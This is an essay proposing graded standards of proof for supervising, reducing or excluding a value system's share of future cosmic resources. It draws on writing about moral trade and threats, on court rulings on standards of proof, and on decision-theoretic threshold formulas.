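# Graded standards of proof for restricting a value system's share of the long-term future

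## What would it mean to match proof to the severity of a restriction?

A standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a decision-maker may act on it. Courts require stronger evidence to take away someone's liberty than to award money. Writers on the long-term future have asked how people might divide the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies among groups that want to do very different things with them. Some of those groups may have aims so abhorrent that the rest would want to watch them closely, give them less, or shut them out. Such restrictions are still hypothetical, but as in court, the harsher ones might need stronger proof because they generally do more damage if they are mistaken.

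A value system here is a set of aims and principles that a group or agent would use resources to pursue. Its share is the portion of future resources it may use for its aims.

### Dividing the future

Some people expect the long-term future to be divided among value systems because they doubt that people will ever agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the case for this doubt at length. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but largely because these goods help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life good and someone who thinks lives go well when people get what they want will both vote for better hospitals. With far more advanced technology, each could build the lives they consider best, and those lives would grow less and less alike. Some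 present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

An analogy of this kind gives a reason to doubt convergence, but it cannot show how far apart people would end up. Disagreement alone would not produce a division either, since one side might take everything. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, explains why the sides might prefer to share. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end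 the suffering in those ecosystems. Each side has a 50% chance of winning outright. Victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so the fight has an expected value of 50 to each. Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as most insects, and to keep some copies of everything. If each side rates that outcome at 60, both do better with the deal than with the fight.

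Tomasik stipulates the numbers, but the reasoning holds whenever each side can give up what it values least. It fails for an agent with increasing returns to resources. If value grows with the square of the resources, half of everything is worth only a quarter as much as the whole, while an even chance of getting the whole is worth half as much, so the agent prefers to gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. He also allows that one party might win a race to build advanced AI and keep everything. He expects any division to follow power, because each side's bargaining position depends on how it would do in a fight, so the starting shares may not be fair.

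Deals like the one between ecologists and welfarists are a form of moral trade. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term in *Moral Trade* (2015), defining it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and somewhat about poverty, while Paul gives 10% of his income to the poor and eats meat without qualms. She offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and he accepts. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value more. Forethought applies the idea to dividing up galaxies. Suppose most people want a comfortable, recognisably human civilisation and a minority of total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly the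 best future it could imagine. Elsewhere in the same series, Forethought lists a "grand bargain", a split of the universe's resources between value systems, among the arrangements worth studying, but leaves open whether it would work.

### Terrible uses and threats

Ord judges a trade by whether the parties themselves think it an improvement. As Ord notes, a trade might still be bad for people who took no part in it, and that worry applies strongly to a division of galaxies. A group may do things inside its own share that horrify everyone else, and the beings it creates there may have had no say.

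In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, even though he finds the hobby worthless and would regard a universe of paperclips as a catastrophic waste. He would not extend the same tolerance to sadists who want to use their backyards as "torture chambers", or to people who demand to own suffering slaves, because these uses have victims. Liberal societies already forbid parents to torture their children, even in private, and Carlsmith would give digital minds the same protection. He also warns that the more kinds of difference people accept as grounds for coercion, the closer they come to demanding that everyone hold the same values. His distinction concerns conduct and leaves open how sure anyone must be that a particular neighbour is a sadist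 rather than an eccentric.

Another possible answer is trade. Tomasik treats suffering inside someone else's share as an externality, like pollution. Those who care most about preventing suffering could give stars and planets to factions whose computations happen to involve it, in return for a switch to painless methods. This seems promising where the suffering is a by-product. It works less well with a group that wants the suffering for its own sake, and a faction known for offering resources to prevent cruelty gives others a motive to threaten cruelty.

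MacAskill and Moorhouse regard such threats as a serious danger to any divided future. In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. After an ordinary trade, both parties can agree that the world is no worse. After this threat, Bob will probably wish that Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. If he gives in, his resources go to things he does not value, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat.

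A small number of executed threats could do enormous harm. Forethought supposes that they take up 1% of all resources. If bads and goods weigh equally, even the worst possible threats lower the value of the future by only two percentage points: one for the good that those resources no longer produce and one for the harm they do. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same 1% makes the future worse than nothing. The calculation generalises easily. Let *t* be the fraction of resources that goes to worst-case threats and *w* the weight of bads relative to goods, and let the remaining resources do as much good as possible. The value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is then

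(1 − *t*) − *wt* = 1 − *t*(1 + *w*),

which turns negative once *t* exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). For *w* = 100 the break-even point lies just under 1%, and for *w* = 10 it lies at about 9%.

The size of the danger depends heavily on *w*, which evidence about Alice's intentions will not settle. People who think suffering matters far more than happiness will choose a high value. A high value may also be right if extreme bads take far fewer resources to produce than comparable goods. The argument shows what follows if threats occur on this scale, but it includes no estimate of how often anyone would carry them out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked deeply into the subject. They point out that extortion could do damage even if every victim gave in, because people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing.

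A ban on threats is one possible remedy, but Forethought doubts that anyone can objectively separate threats from lawful pressure. Most legal systems already punish extortion, yet it is hard to say in general when pressure becomes a threat. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her.

The same essay also raises the opposite worry, that majorities who decide what others may do with their resources can forbid things that they care little about but a minority prizes. Forethought's example is the criminal law on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. The majority gets little from these drugs, a minority values them highly, and the harm to society is arguably small. Over the long term, a ban of this kind could close off the most valuable futures altogether if the minority were right about what is valuable.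 A majority could use a rule against abhorrent uses to make such a ban look respectable.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to settle who gets what in the far future. They say early owners of a resource need not keep their advantage, because trade moves resources towards those who value them most. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, and neither dominates its world market today. Where one party's activity harms another, tort liability and other ordinary tools can make prices reflect the harm. This is a fair objection to any plan that sorts value systems by merit, but it does less to remove the problem of proof. Markets serve those who can pay, which the victims inside a sadist's share probably cannot, so protecting them would require laws. Someone would then have to decide who had broken those laws,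 or was about to, and on what evidence.

### Four options and two errors

Decision-makers who face a suspect value system have four options. They can leave it with a full share, meaning whatever it would otherwise have received, with no special conditions. They can impose supervision, which lets it keep that share while others watch how it uses the resources and bar certain uses. They can impose a reduced share, which is less than the full share but more than nothing. Or they can choose exclusion, which leaves it no share.

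Carlsmith's paperclip sect shows how these options differ. Suppose there is a rumour that the sect has begun to run its factories on enslaved minds that suffer. With a full share, the sect's neighbours take its word that the rumour is false. Under supervision, inspectors can enter the factories and forbid the sect to run any mind that might suffer, though it may make as many paperclips as before. With a reduced share, the sect loses some of its galaxies but can do as it likes with the rest, while exclusion closes its factories permanently.

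The neighbours can make two kinds of error. Wrongful restriction means restricting a value system that is not abhorrent, as when a majority bans a harmless minority practice. Wrongful inclusion means leaving an abhorrent value system free to use resources, as when a community gives Alice a full share and she carries out her threats. Better evidence can make both errors rarer. With the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof leads to fewer wrongful restrictions but more wrongful inclusions, and a laxer standard does the reverse.

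The harm from a mistaken restriction also depends on which restriction is chosen. If the rumour is false, supervision takes some of the sect's privacy and some of the inspectors' time, whereas exclusion takes everything the sect would have done with its galaxies. Exclusion may also be hard to undo. Tomasik argues that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave to settle it, because bargaining and checking on one another become so slow over intergalactic distances. If a group were excluded at that stage and later cleared, others might have long since occupied its share. Evidence would also be thin that early, since most value systems would not yet have done anything with the resources at stake.

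The standard of proof, which sets how much must be proved, is easy to confuse with the burden of proof, which sets who must prove it and therefore who loses if the evidence falls short. Suppose the standard is a probability of 0.9, and the evidence puts the probability that the sect is abhorrent at 0.5. If the accusers bear the burden, the sect keeps its share. If the sect must prove its innocence to the same standard, it loses its share. The outcome depends entirely on who bears the burden whenever the probability that the sect is abhorrent is between 0.1 and 0.9. A high standard therefore protects a value system only if its accusers bear the burden, and the graded scheme places it on them throughout.

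### The proposal

Each tier of a graded scheme pairs one restriction with the standard of proof required to impose it. Supervising a value system requires a fairly modest standard, reducing its share requires a higher one, and excluding it requires the highest. If the evidence does not meet even the lowest standard, the system keeps its full share. A standard stated as a minimum probability is called a threshold. With illustrative thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, a value system that is abhorrent with probability 0.8 would lose part of its share.

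It may be impossible to give each restriction its own threshold. When the only choice is whether to act, a single threshold follows from how bad each of the two possible errors would be. With four options, the case for reducing a share depends partly on how well supervision would have worked, so nobody can set the threshold for one restriction without considering the others. The thresholds may also work badly together. They might be in the wrong order, so that evidence strong enough to exclude a value system would be too weak to justify supervising it. Even if the order is right, a series of small restrictions, each requiring only modest proof, could leave a value system with almost no share of the future.

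A brief search found no published scheme of this kind for value systems, though one may exist in the scholarly literature. The scheme here draws on other fields. Decision theory relates thresholds to how bad errors would be. Work on toleration, including John Rawls's discussion of intolerant groups, covers what a group must have done, or be about to do, before others may restrict it. The idea of grading proof by what is at stake comes from law, where judges have applied it in actual cases.

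## How do courts vary the proof they require?

American courts require stronger proof when more is at stake, while English courts mostly apply one standard in civil cases, however much the parties stand to lose. Their reasons are easy to compare because both have had to decide how sure a judge must be before taking children from their parents, and they reached opposite answers.

American law has five main steps:

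| Action | Standard | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping someone briefly in the street | Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest a crime, and more than a hunch |
| Arresting someone | Probable cause | Facts that would lead a careful person to believe the suspect committed a crime |
| Ordering someone to pay damages | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not |
| Confining someone indefinitely in a mental hospital, or ending a parent's rights | Clear and convincing evidence | Well above "more likely than not", but below the criminal standard |
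| Convicting someone of a crime | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains |

Reasonable suspicion and probable cause govern what the police may do while they investigate. The other three standards apply when a court decides a case.

### Three standards at trial

In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a New York juvenile decision and held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt whenever a child faces confinement for something that would be a crime in an adult. The trial judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases, and the judge conceded that the proof might not meet the criminal standard. The boy went to a training school for 18 months, and extensions could have kept him there for six years.

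Justice Brennan's opinion for the Court rests mainly on what a defendant can lose, including his freedom and good name. Brennan also thought the public needs the high standard. If courts convicted on weaker proof, people would wonder whether the innocent were in prison and whether they themselves might be next.

Justice Harlan agreed with the result and gave a more general account, which the Court has since quoted. A judge or jury can only form a belief about what probably happened, and will sometimes convict the innocent or free the guilty. Since the standard of proof affects how often each error occurs, Harlan concluded that it should depend on how bad each error is. In a private suit over money, a mistaken verdict for one side is generally no worse than one for the other, so "more likely than not" is the natural standard. In a criminal case, he considered a false conviction far worse than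 a false acquittal. A false conviction corresponds to wrongful restriction of a value system, and a false acquittal to wrongful inclusion.

Harlan treated this ranking as a basic value of American society and did not argue for it at length. The philosopher Larry Laudan disputes what follows from it, arguing that Americans are much more likely to become victims of a violent reoffender than to be falsely convicted. He once suggested a criminal standard of around 65%. The philosopher Lewis Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, notes that critics have attacked Laudan's statistics but thinks the argument still needs an answer. If crime became bad enough, the same reasoning would let courts imprison people on reasonable suspicion, which Ross finds unacceptable. He defends the high standard on the grounds that a conviction blames someone on the community's behalf, and people should not blame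 someone without fully believing that he did it. Quarantine does not blame the patient, so a 50% chance of infection might be enough to confine someone in an epidemic of a deadly disease.

A restriction on a value system could be a judgement about what a group deserves or a precaution, like quarantine. If it expresses a judgement that the group deserves nothing, Ross's argument supports a high standard of proof however great the danger. If it is a precaution, the standard depends on the harm from each kind of error, and a severe enough danger could lower it.

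The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) dealt with confinement as a precaution. Frank Addington had been in Texas mental hospitals many times when his mother asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He accepted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough, while Addington wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard between the two.

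Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, explained why it rejected both alternatives. A preponderance was too weak because confinement takes away a person's liberty and often damages their reputation. Everyone behaves oddly at times, and a jury might commit someone over a few strange episodes. Burger thought a patient should not have to bear half the risk of error when a mistake would hurt the patient far more than it would hurt the state. The criminal standard was too strict because Texas was not punishing Addington, and because doctors and relatives would keep observing a patient and could correct a mistaken commitment. Releasing someone seriously ill may also harm that person, so erring on the side of release is not clearly better. Burger also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous.

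This doubt about psychiatry does not fit Harlan's account. Harlan based the standard of proof on the harm each kind of error does, and a mistaken confinement is no less harmful because the evidence was poor. If anything, poor evidence makes mistakes more common. Burger worried instead that a standard nobody could meet would in effect abolish civil commitment. People who want to exclude a value system might have the same difficulty, because they too would often be making predictions. An exclusion rule that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt might never apply to anyone, which would be a defect only if some exclusions are worth making on weaker evidence.

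In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to apply the same intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, to permanently ending parents' rights. New York had taken three children from their parents and later asked a court to free them for adoption. State law required proof of "permanent neglect" by only a preponderance of the evidence. Justice Blackmun pointed out in the majority opinion that New York required clear and convincing evidence even to find someone guilty of a traffic infraction.

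Blackmun thought the standard should reflect both the importance of the interest at stake and the permanence of the loss. Parents who lost such a case could never again visit or communicate with their children, and in practice the decision was final. He also reasoned that wrongly finding neglect would destroy a family unnecessarily, while failing to prove real neglect would usually leave the child in foster care, in what he called "an uneasy status quo".

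Blackmun also gave reasons to expect errors. The definition of neglect was vague and left room for a judge's own values. The parents in these cases were often poor and badly educated, while the state had expert witnesses, specialist lawyers and no fixed limit on what it could spend. The state could also try again if it lost, as New York had done after an earlier petition against the Santoskys failed. The majority still did not require the criminal standard, because a parent's lack of affection or foresight is hard to prove to that degree. States could set a higher standard than the Court required, and Congress already required proof beyond reasonable doubt before a state could end the rights of Native American parents.

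Justice Rehnquist's dissent objected that the majority had singled out one safeguard when it should have judged the system as a whole. New York also gave parents lawyers, several hearings and years of help to get their children back. Blackmun replied that lawyers and hearings give the judge information, whereas only the standard of proof sets how confident the judge must be. His reply is correct but does not fully answer the objection. Two courts with the same standard can make very different numbers of mistakes if one gathers better evidence, so the standard cannot be the only protection for an innocent family or an innocent value system.

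The intermediate standard is still the exception in American civil law. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay. Employers do not owe overtime to "outside salesmen", and the lower courts had required the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its workers were in this group. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough, since this is the default standard and lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. It allowed a higher standard only if a statute or the Constitution requires one, or in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking their citizenship.

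The workers argued that the public has an interest in fair wages and that employers control most of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that both points are equally true of employment discrimination, where a preponderance of the evidence is enough. The importance of an interest therefore does not by itself raise the standard. Except where a statute requires it and in some free speech cases, American courts raise the standard mainly when the state threatens to do something drastic to a particular person.

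### Stops and arrests

Intrusiveness also explains the standards that apply before trial. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men repeatedly walk past the same shop window, look inside and confer. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down their clothes and found guns. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search because he could point to specific facts and the intrusion was limited, even though he lacked the probable cause needed for an arrest. Under a similar rule, police in the United Kingdom may stop and search someone if they have "reasonable grounds for suspicion" (Ross).

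The Supreme Court has since described reasonable suspicion as considerably weaker than a preponderance of the evidence, so police may stop someone who is probably innocent. This low standard has two justifications. A stop is short, so a mistaken one does less damage than a mistaken conviction. A stop also produces evidence that can show it was a mistake, and the police have to let the person go if they find nothing, whereas a trial is meant to settle the matter.

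### One civil standard

English courts took a different approach in two cases about child abuse. Under the Children Act 1989, a court may place a child in care only if the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. In *In re H*, a 15-year-old girl said that her mother's partner had repeatedly raped her. A jury acquitted him, but the local authority wanted to protect her three younger sisters. The trial judge thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth but could not find this more likely than not.

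Lord Nicholls's judgment in *In re H* (1996) kept to the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities. He understood the instinct that a court should be surer before accepting a grave allegation, but he thought the ordinary standard already allowed for it, because serious wrongdoing is usually less common than minor wrongdoing and an improbable event takes stronger evidence to establish. A third standard between the civil and criminal ones would also need a definition and a rule for when it applied, and he expected it to add confusion without changing many results.

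Lawyers and judges condensed this into the slogan that more serious allegations need more cogent evidence. The barrister John Hayes (2008) recounts in *Farewell to the Cogent Evidence Test* that the ruling stood for over twelve years. The House of Lords then abandoned the slogan in *In re B (Children)* (2008), another case in which a judge could neither accept nor rule out an allegation of sexual abuse. Baroness Hale held that the standard was the simple balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less", and did not rise with the seriousness of the allegation or of the consequences. The following year the UK Supreme Court called this settled law, in a case where the trial judge had approved a child's placement for adoption.

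Hale reasoned that an allegation can be serious without being unlikely. Murder is rare, but if someone finds a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby, murder is not an improbable explanation. Drug abuse does children great harm and is depressingly common. Hale also used the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park, which is almost certainly a dog if it is on the grass where people walk their dogs, but may well be a lion if it is beside an open lion enclosure at the zoo.

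Hale argued that the consequences are serious whichever way the court errs, since it may break up a family if it wrongly accepts the allegation or leave a child with an abuser if it wrongly rejects it. This is the strongest part of the English case because it uses Harlan's own method, which also leads to the balance of probabilities if the two errors are about equally bad. Hale and Blackmun could therefore agree on how to choose a standard while disagreeing about how bad each error was in the cases before them.

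The legal background explains part of that disagreement. Blackmun could call the result of a failed case an uneasy status quo because the children were already in foster care and a judge could keep them there. In England, a local authority must meet the same test of significant harm to get either a care order or a milder supervision order, under which the child usually stays at home while a social worker monitors the family. If it cannot meet the test, it gets neither. A wrongful rejection is more dangerous when no lighter measure remains, which weakens the case for a high standard of proof.

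Lord Hoffmann added in *In re B* that the law treats a fact as true if a party proves it and as false otherwise, so judges may not act on a finding that something might have happened. This rule protects families from losing their children on suspicion alone. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reports that, as a result, only a proven past event can establish that future harm is likely. The seriousness of the harm does matter when courts assess that likelihood, because *In re H* defines future harm as "likely" if there is a real possibility of it that nobody could sensibly ignore, given how grave it would be.

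English law therefore suggests an alternative to a graded scheme. A tribunal could decide the facts about a value system by one standard and then ask which restriction would be proportionate. But a binary finding discards information about how likely those facts are. When choosing between supervision and permanent exclusion, the tribunal would treat a 0.51 probability that a group tortures digital minds the same as a 0.99 probability. It would ignore a probability of 0.49, even if supervision imposed little burden and the possible harm were enormous.

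*Balancing Probabilities*, by Rothstein, Centa and Adams, describes how Canadian judges once required stronger proof within the civil standard when a case involved fraud, professional misconduct or a suspicious will, often explaining that such findings carry a lasting stigma. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this approach in *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), in which a man said that a supervisor had sexually assaulted him at a residential school decades earlier. The court held that there is one civil standard, and that evidence must always be clear and cogent enough to meet it. One of its reasons was that a higher standard for serious cases would imply that judges could examine other cases less carefully.

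Australia's rule lies between the two traditions. *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938) was a divorce case in which a husband accused his wife of adultery. In the High Court, Justice Dixon wrote that a judge must actually be persuaded of an allegation, and that whether the judge is persuaded depends on how serious and how unlikely the allegation is and how grave the consequences would be. He added that "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences" should not be enough for a serious finding. Australian courts have since explained that this is still the civil standard, applied with more care. The House of Lords used similar language in *In the Matter of D* (2008), decided on the same day as *In re B*, calling the civil standard "finite and unvarying" but accepting that a tribunal might sometimes have to examine the facts "more anxiously".

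It is unclear how a judge should follow such advice. It may mean that the judge should be surer than usual, which in effect raises the standard, or that the judge should ask for fuller evidence before deciding. A second interview is more likely to change a probability of 0.6 based on a single interview than one based on a thorough investigation. A tribunal could sensibly insist on thorough evidence in serious cases without raising the standard.

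### Unlikely claims and costly mistakes

Redmayne (1999), in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, thought the conflicts in English case law came from confusion about the basic concepts. He separated two components of proof, probability (how likely a claim is to be true) and utility (how good or bad each outcome would be). An allegation's initial improbability concerns probability, while the harm from a mistaken decision concerns utility. The two are easy to confuse because either can lead a court to ask for stronger evidence.

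Suppose inspectors find evidence that a group is torturing digital minds, and that evidence is 20 times as likely if the accusation is true than if it is false. Their conclusion should also depend on the prior probability, which is how probable the accusation was before they looked. The simplest way to combine the two is with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The inspectors multiply the old odds by 20 to get the new odds.

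For a group with a prior of 0.30, perhaps because many of its close allies tortured minds, the odds begin at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The evidence raises them to about 8.6, which is a probability of about 0.90. For Carlsmith's kind and law-abiding paperclip sect, the prior might be 0.01. Its odds begin at 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and rise to about 0.20, which is a probability of about 0.17. On a balance of probabilities, which is a standard of 0.5, the same evidence is easily enough against the first group but falls far short against the sect.

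In general, let *p* be the prior probability, *τ* the threshold, and *L* the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true. The probability reaches the threshold when

*L* ≥ [*τ*/(1 − *τ*)] × [(1 − *p*)/*p*].

The first bracket depends only on the threshold and the second only on the prior. The table gives the value of *L* at which the evidence reaches each threshold:

| Prior probability | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.9 |
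|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 891 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 means the evidence must be nine times as strong, whatever the prior, while lowering the prior from 0.30 to 0.01 means it must be about 42 times as strong at any threshold. A court that requires much more evidence of murder than of careless driving may therefore be applying the same standard to both, but starting from a lower prior for murder.

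Lord Nicholls's argument concerned the prior, or how probable an event was to begin with. Lord Hoffmann said in *Re B* that common sense, not law, requires judges to consider this. Harlan's argument was about the threshold of proof. Hale was right that the seriousness of an allegation does not make it improbable, but this does not weaken Harlan's argument, because a mistake can do serious harm however common the wrongdoing is. Justice Dixon's remarks in *Briginshaw* mix the two arguments by listing both unlikelihood and gravity as reasons for caution.

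The mixture could lead a tribunal to count the same consideration twice. If the 0.17 already accounts for the rarity of groups that torture digital minds, the tribunal should not also raise the threshold because the accusation is far-fetched. It may still raise the threshold because exclusion would do great damage to an innocent group.

The choice of prior also needs care, because groups that face accusations are not a random sample of all value systems, just as animals beside an open lion enclosure are not a random sample of animals in London. An accusation might come from people who have seen something, but it might also come from rivals who hope to receive the excluded group's galaxies, in which case it should raise the probability that the accusation is true very little.

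### Few steps, fixed in advance

Courts rarely adjust the standard of proof from case to case. In *Santosky*, the majority noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had never approved doing so, because the parties and the judge must know from the start how the court will divide the risk of error. The Court has also resisted adding intermediate standards. In *Dunaway v. New York* (1979), police had taken a murder suspect to the station for questioning without probable cause. New York argued that this was less than an arrest and should need less justification. The Court disagreed, partly because police officers have little time to weigh competing interests and need a single familiar standard.

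Each standard of proof covers a very wide range of cases. Ross points out that prosecutors must meet the same standard for petty theft in a local court as for war crimes at the International Criminal Court. English judges use the same standard for a dispute over an overgrown hedge as for removing a child from their family. Ross sees some fairness in treating everyone alike but also finds it strange, since people normally want to be surer before making a bigger bet. There are old exceptions, such as the US Constitution's requirement that a treason conviction rest on two witnesses to the same act or a confession in open court.

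The standard of proof does not exactly follow the severity of the outcome either. New York requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to send a boy to a training school for 18 months, but only clear and convincing evidence to end a parent's rights permanently. Yet Blackmun himself called delinquency findings at least partly reversible and the loss of parental rights irrevocable. The difference comes largely from the criminal charge in the boy's case and the difficulty of proving facts about family relationships. Even England takes the type of proceeding into account. In 2002 the House of Lords required the criminal standard for anti-social behaviour orders, which barred people from particular places or activities, although it classified the proceedings as civil.

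Legal practice is therefore a precedent for giving each kind of restriction its own standard, but not for adjusting the standard to each value system. A tribunal that chose the standard after hearing the evidence could choose the one that produced the result it wanted. This would be especially tempting when the judges' own value systems stood to gain from an exclusion, so the standards would have to be set before anyone knew which groups would face them.

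## How are thresholds set when there are more than two options?

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan published a formula for how sure a jury should be before it convicts, based on how bad it is to convict an innocent person and how bad it is to acquit a guilty one. The same method can set thresholds for supervision, reduced shares and exclusion, but the threshold for each restriction then depends on which other restrictions are available.

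### A single restriction

Suppose the neighbours of Carlsmith's paperclip sect can only exclude it or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the sect is abhorrent, after the neighbours have weighed all the evidence. If they exclude it, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If they leave it alone, they are wrong with probability *p*. Exclusion has the lower expected cost when

*p* × (cost of wrongful inclusion) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of wrongful restriction).

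Dividing both sides by the cost of wrongful restriction and collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > 1 / (1 + cost of wrongful inclusion / cost of wrongful restriction).

Kaplan's own version compares acquitting a guilty person with convicting an innocent one, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains. If the false conviction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if the false acquittal is ten times as bad, it is about 0.09.

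The ten-to-one figure comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Kaplan's formula uses the figure to compare how harmful the two kinds of error are, although Blackstone's remark sounds like a target for how many of each a court should make. The two ratios can differ widely. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, gives an example about a drug that relieves nausea in pregnancy but may cause birth defects. The drug's benefits are worth $300 million, and any birth defects would do $1 billion in damage. Page assumes that if a court finds the manufacturer liable, companies will stop making drugs like it. Losing a safe drug costs $300 million. Keeping a harmful one costs $700 million, because the women who take it still get relief from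 nausea. The threshold is therefore 300/(300 + 700), or 0.3.

Page then imagines 1,000 such cases. The evidence puts the probability of harm at 0.1 in 300 of them, 0.4 in 500 and 0.8 in 200. Courts that use the 0.3 threshold find liability in the last two groups, where they can expect 340 of the 700 drugs to be safe, and they can expect to miss 30 harmful drugs in the first group. Wrongly finding liability is three-sevenths as bad as missing a harmful drug, but the courts can expect to make the first error 34 times for every 3 times they make the second. The numbers of errors depend on the evidence as well as the threshold, so no threshold can guarantee ten errors of one kind for each error of the other.

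In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) states the rule in odds. Regulators should prohibit an activity when the odds that it is harmful exceed the loss from prohibiting a harmless activity divided by the gain from prohibiting a harmful one. This ratio equals *τ*/(1 − *τ*), the first bracket in the earlier formula for how strong the evidence must be. In Kaplow's medical comparison, if a treatment does 100 times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one, a doctor should give it whenever the chance of illness is above about 1%. He criticises the preponderance standard for ignoring such differences between gains and losses. His rule covers decisions that control future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear power plant. Most restrictions on a value system would be of this kind. He derives a different rule for penalties meant to deter harmful acts.

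### The value of correct decisions

Kaplan's formula mentions only errors, but a trial has four possible outcomes, and people may also care how good the two correct ones are. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who was sceptical of using such models at trial, worked through all four in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He imagines a juror who most wants to convict the guilty, which gets a value of 1, and least wants to convict the innocent, which gets 0. The juror places the other outcomes on this scale by comparing them with gambles. If acquitting an innocent person seems exactly as good as a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst, its value is 2/3. Suppose the same method gives acquitting a guilty person a value of 1/2. Convicting then has an expected value of *p*, and acquitting has an expected value of

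*p*/2 + 2(1 − *p*)/3 = (4 − *p*)/6.

Convicting is better when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

In general, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is how much better the correct decision is than the mistaken one when the defendant is innocent, and *b* is the same difference when the defendant is guilty. In Tribe's example, *a* is 2/3 and *b* is 1/2, so the threshold is again 4/7.

Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, surveys the debate that followed and works through a set of values from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist. Convicting a guilty person is worth 1, acquitting an innocent one 0, acquitting a guilty one −1 and convicting an innocent one −10. A false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, as Blackstone's remark suggests, but *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, so the threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83, which is lower than Kaplan's.

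The phrase "ten times as bad" also depends on where the scale starts, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's values leaves *a*, *b* and the threshold unchanged, but a false conviction then has a value of −20 and a false acquittal −11, so the first looks less than twice as bad as the second. For this reason, Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, call Blackstone's ratio unintelligible when people apply it to the values of outcomes. Jellema reports that the proposals they collected, which all accept ten to one but value correct outcomes differently, give thresholds from 0.55 to 0.95. Changing Lillquist's values produces figures near both ends. If convicting the guilty is worth 7, the threshold falls to 10/18, or 0.56. If convicting the guilty is worth 0 and acquitting the innocent is worth 9, it rises to 19/20,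 or 0.95.

This criticism applies more to a common reading of Kaplan's formula than to the formula itself. Tribe notes in a footnote that the two losses in Kaplan's formula already stand for differences between outcomes. The formula works if the loss from wrongful restriction is how much worse it is to restrict a benign value system than to leave it alone, and the loss from wrongful inclusion is how much worse it is to leave an abhorrent system alone than to restrict it. The losses below are defined this way.

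The formula still needs numbers, and there is no agreed way to find them. Jellema tries to find them for an imaginary law that lets courts send repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. He first assigns −1 to leaving a dangerous person free, −0.1 to detaining a harmless person, −0.05 to detaining a dangerous person and 0 to leaving a harmless person free. These values give a threshold of about 0.1, which Jellema rejects because courts could then detain people on slight suspicion. The −0.1 came from an author who was comparing three days in hospital with a killing. Jellema changes the value of detaining a harmless person to −0.7 and that of detaining a dangerous person to −0.35, which raises the threshold to about 0.52.

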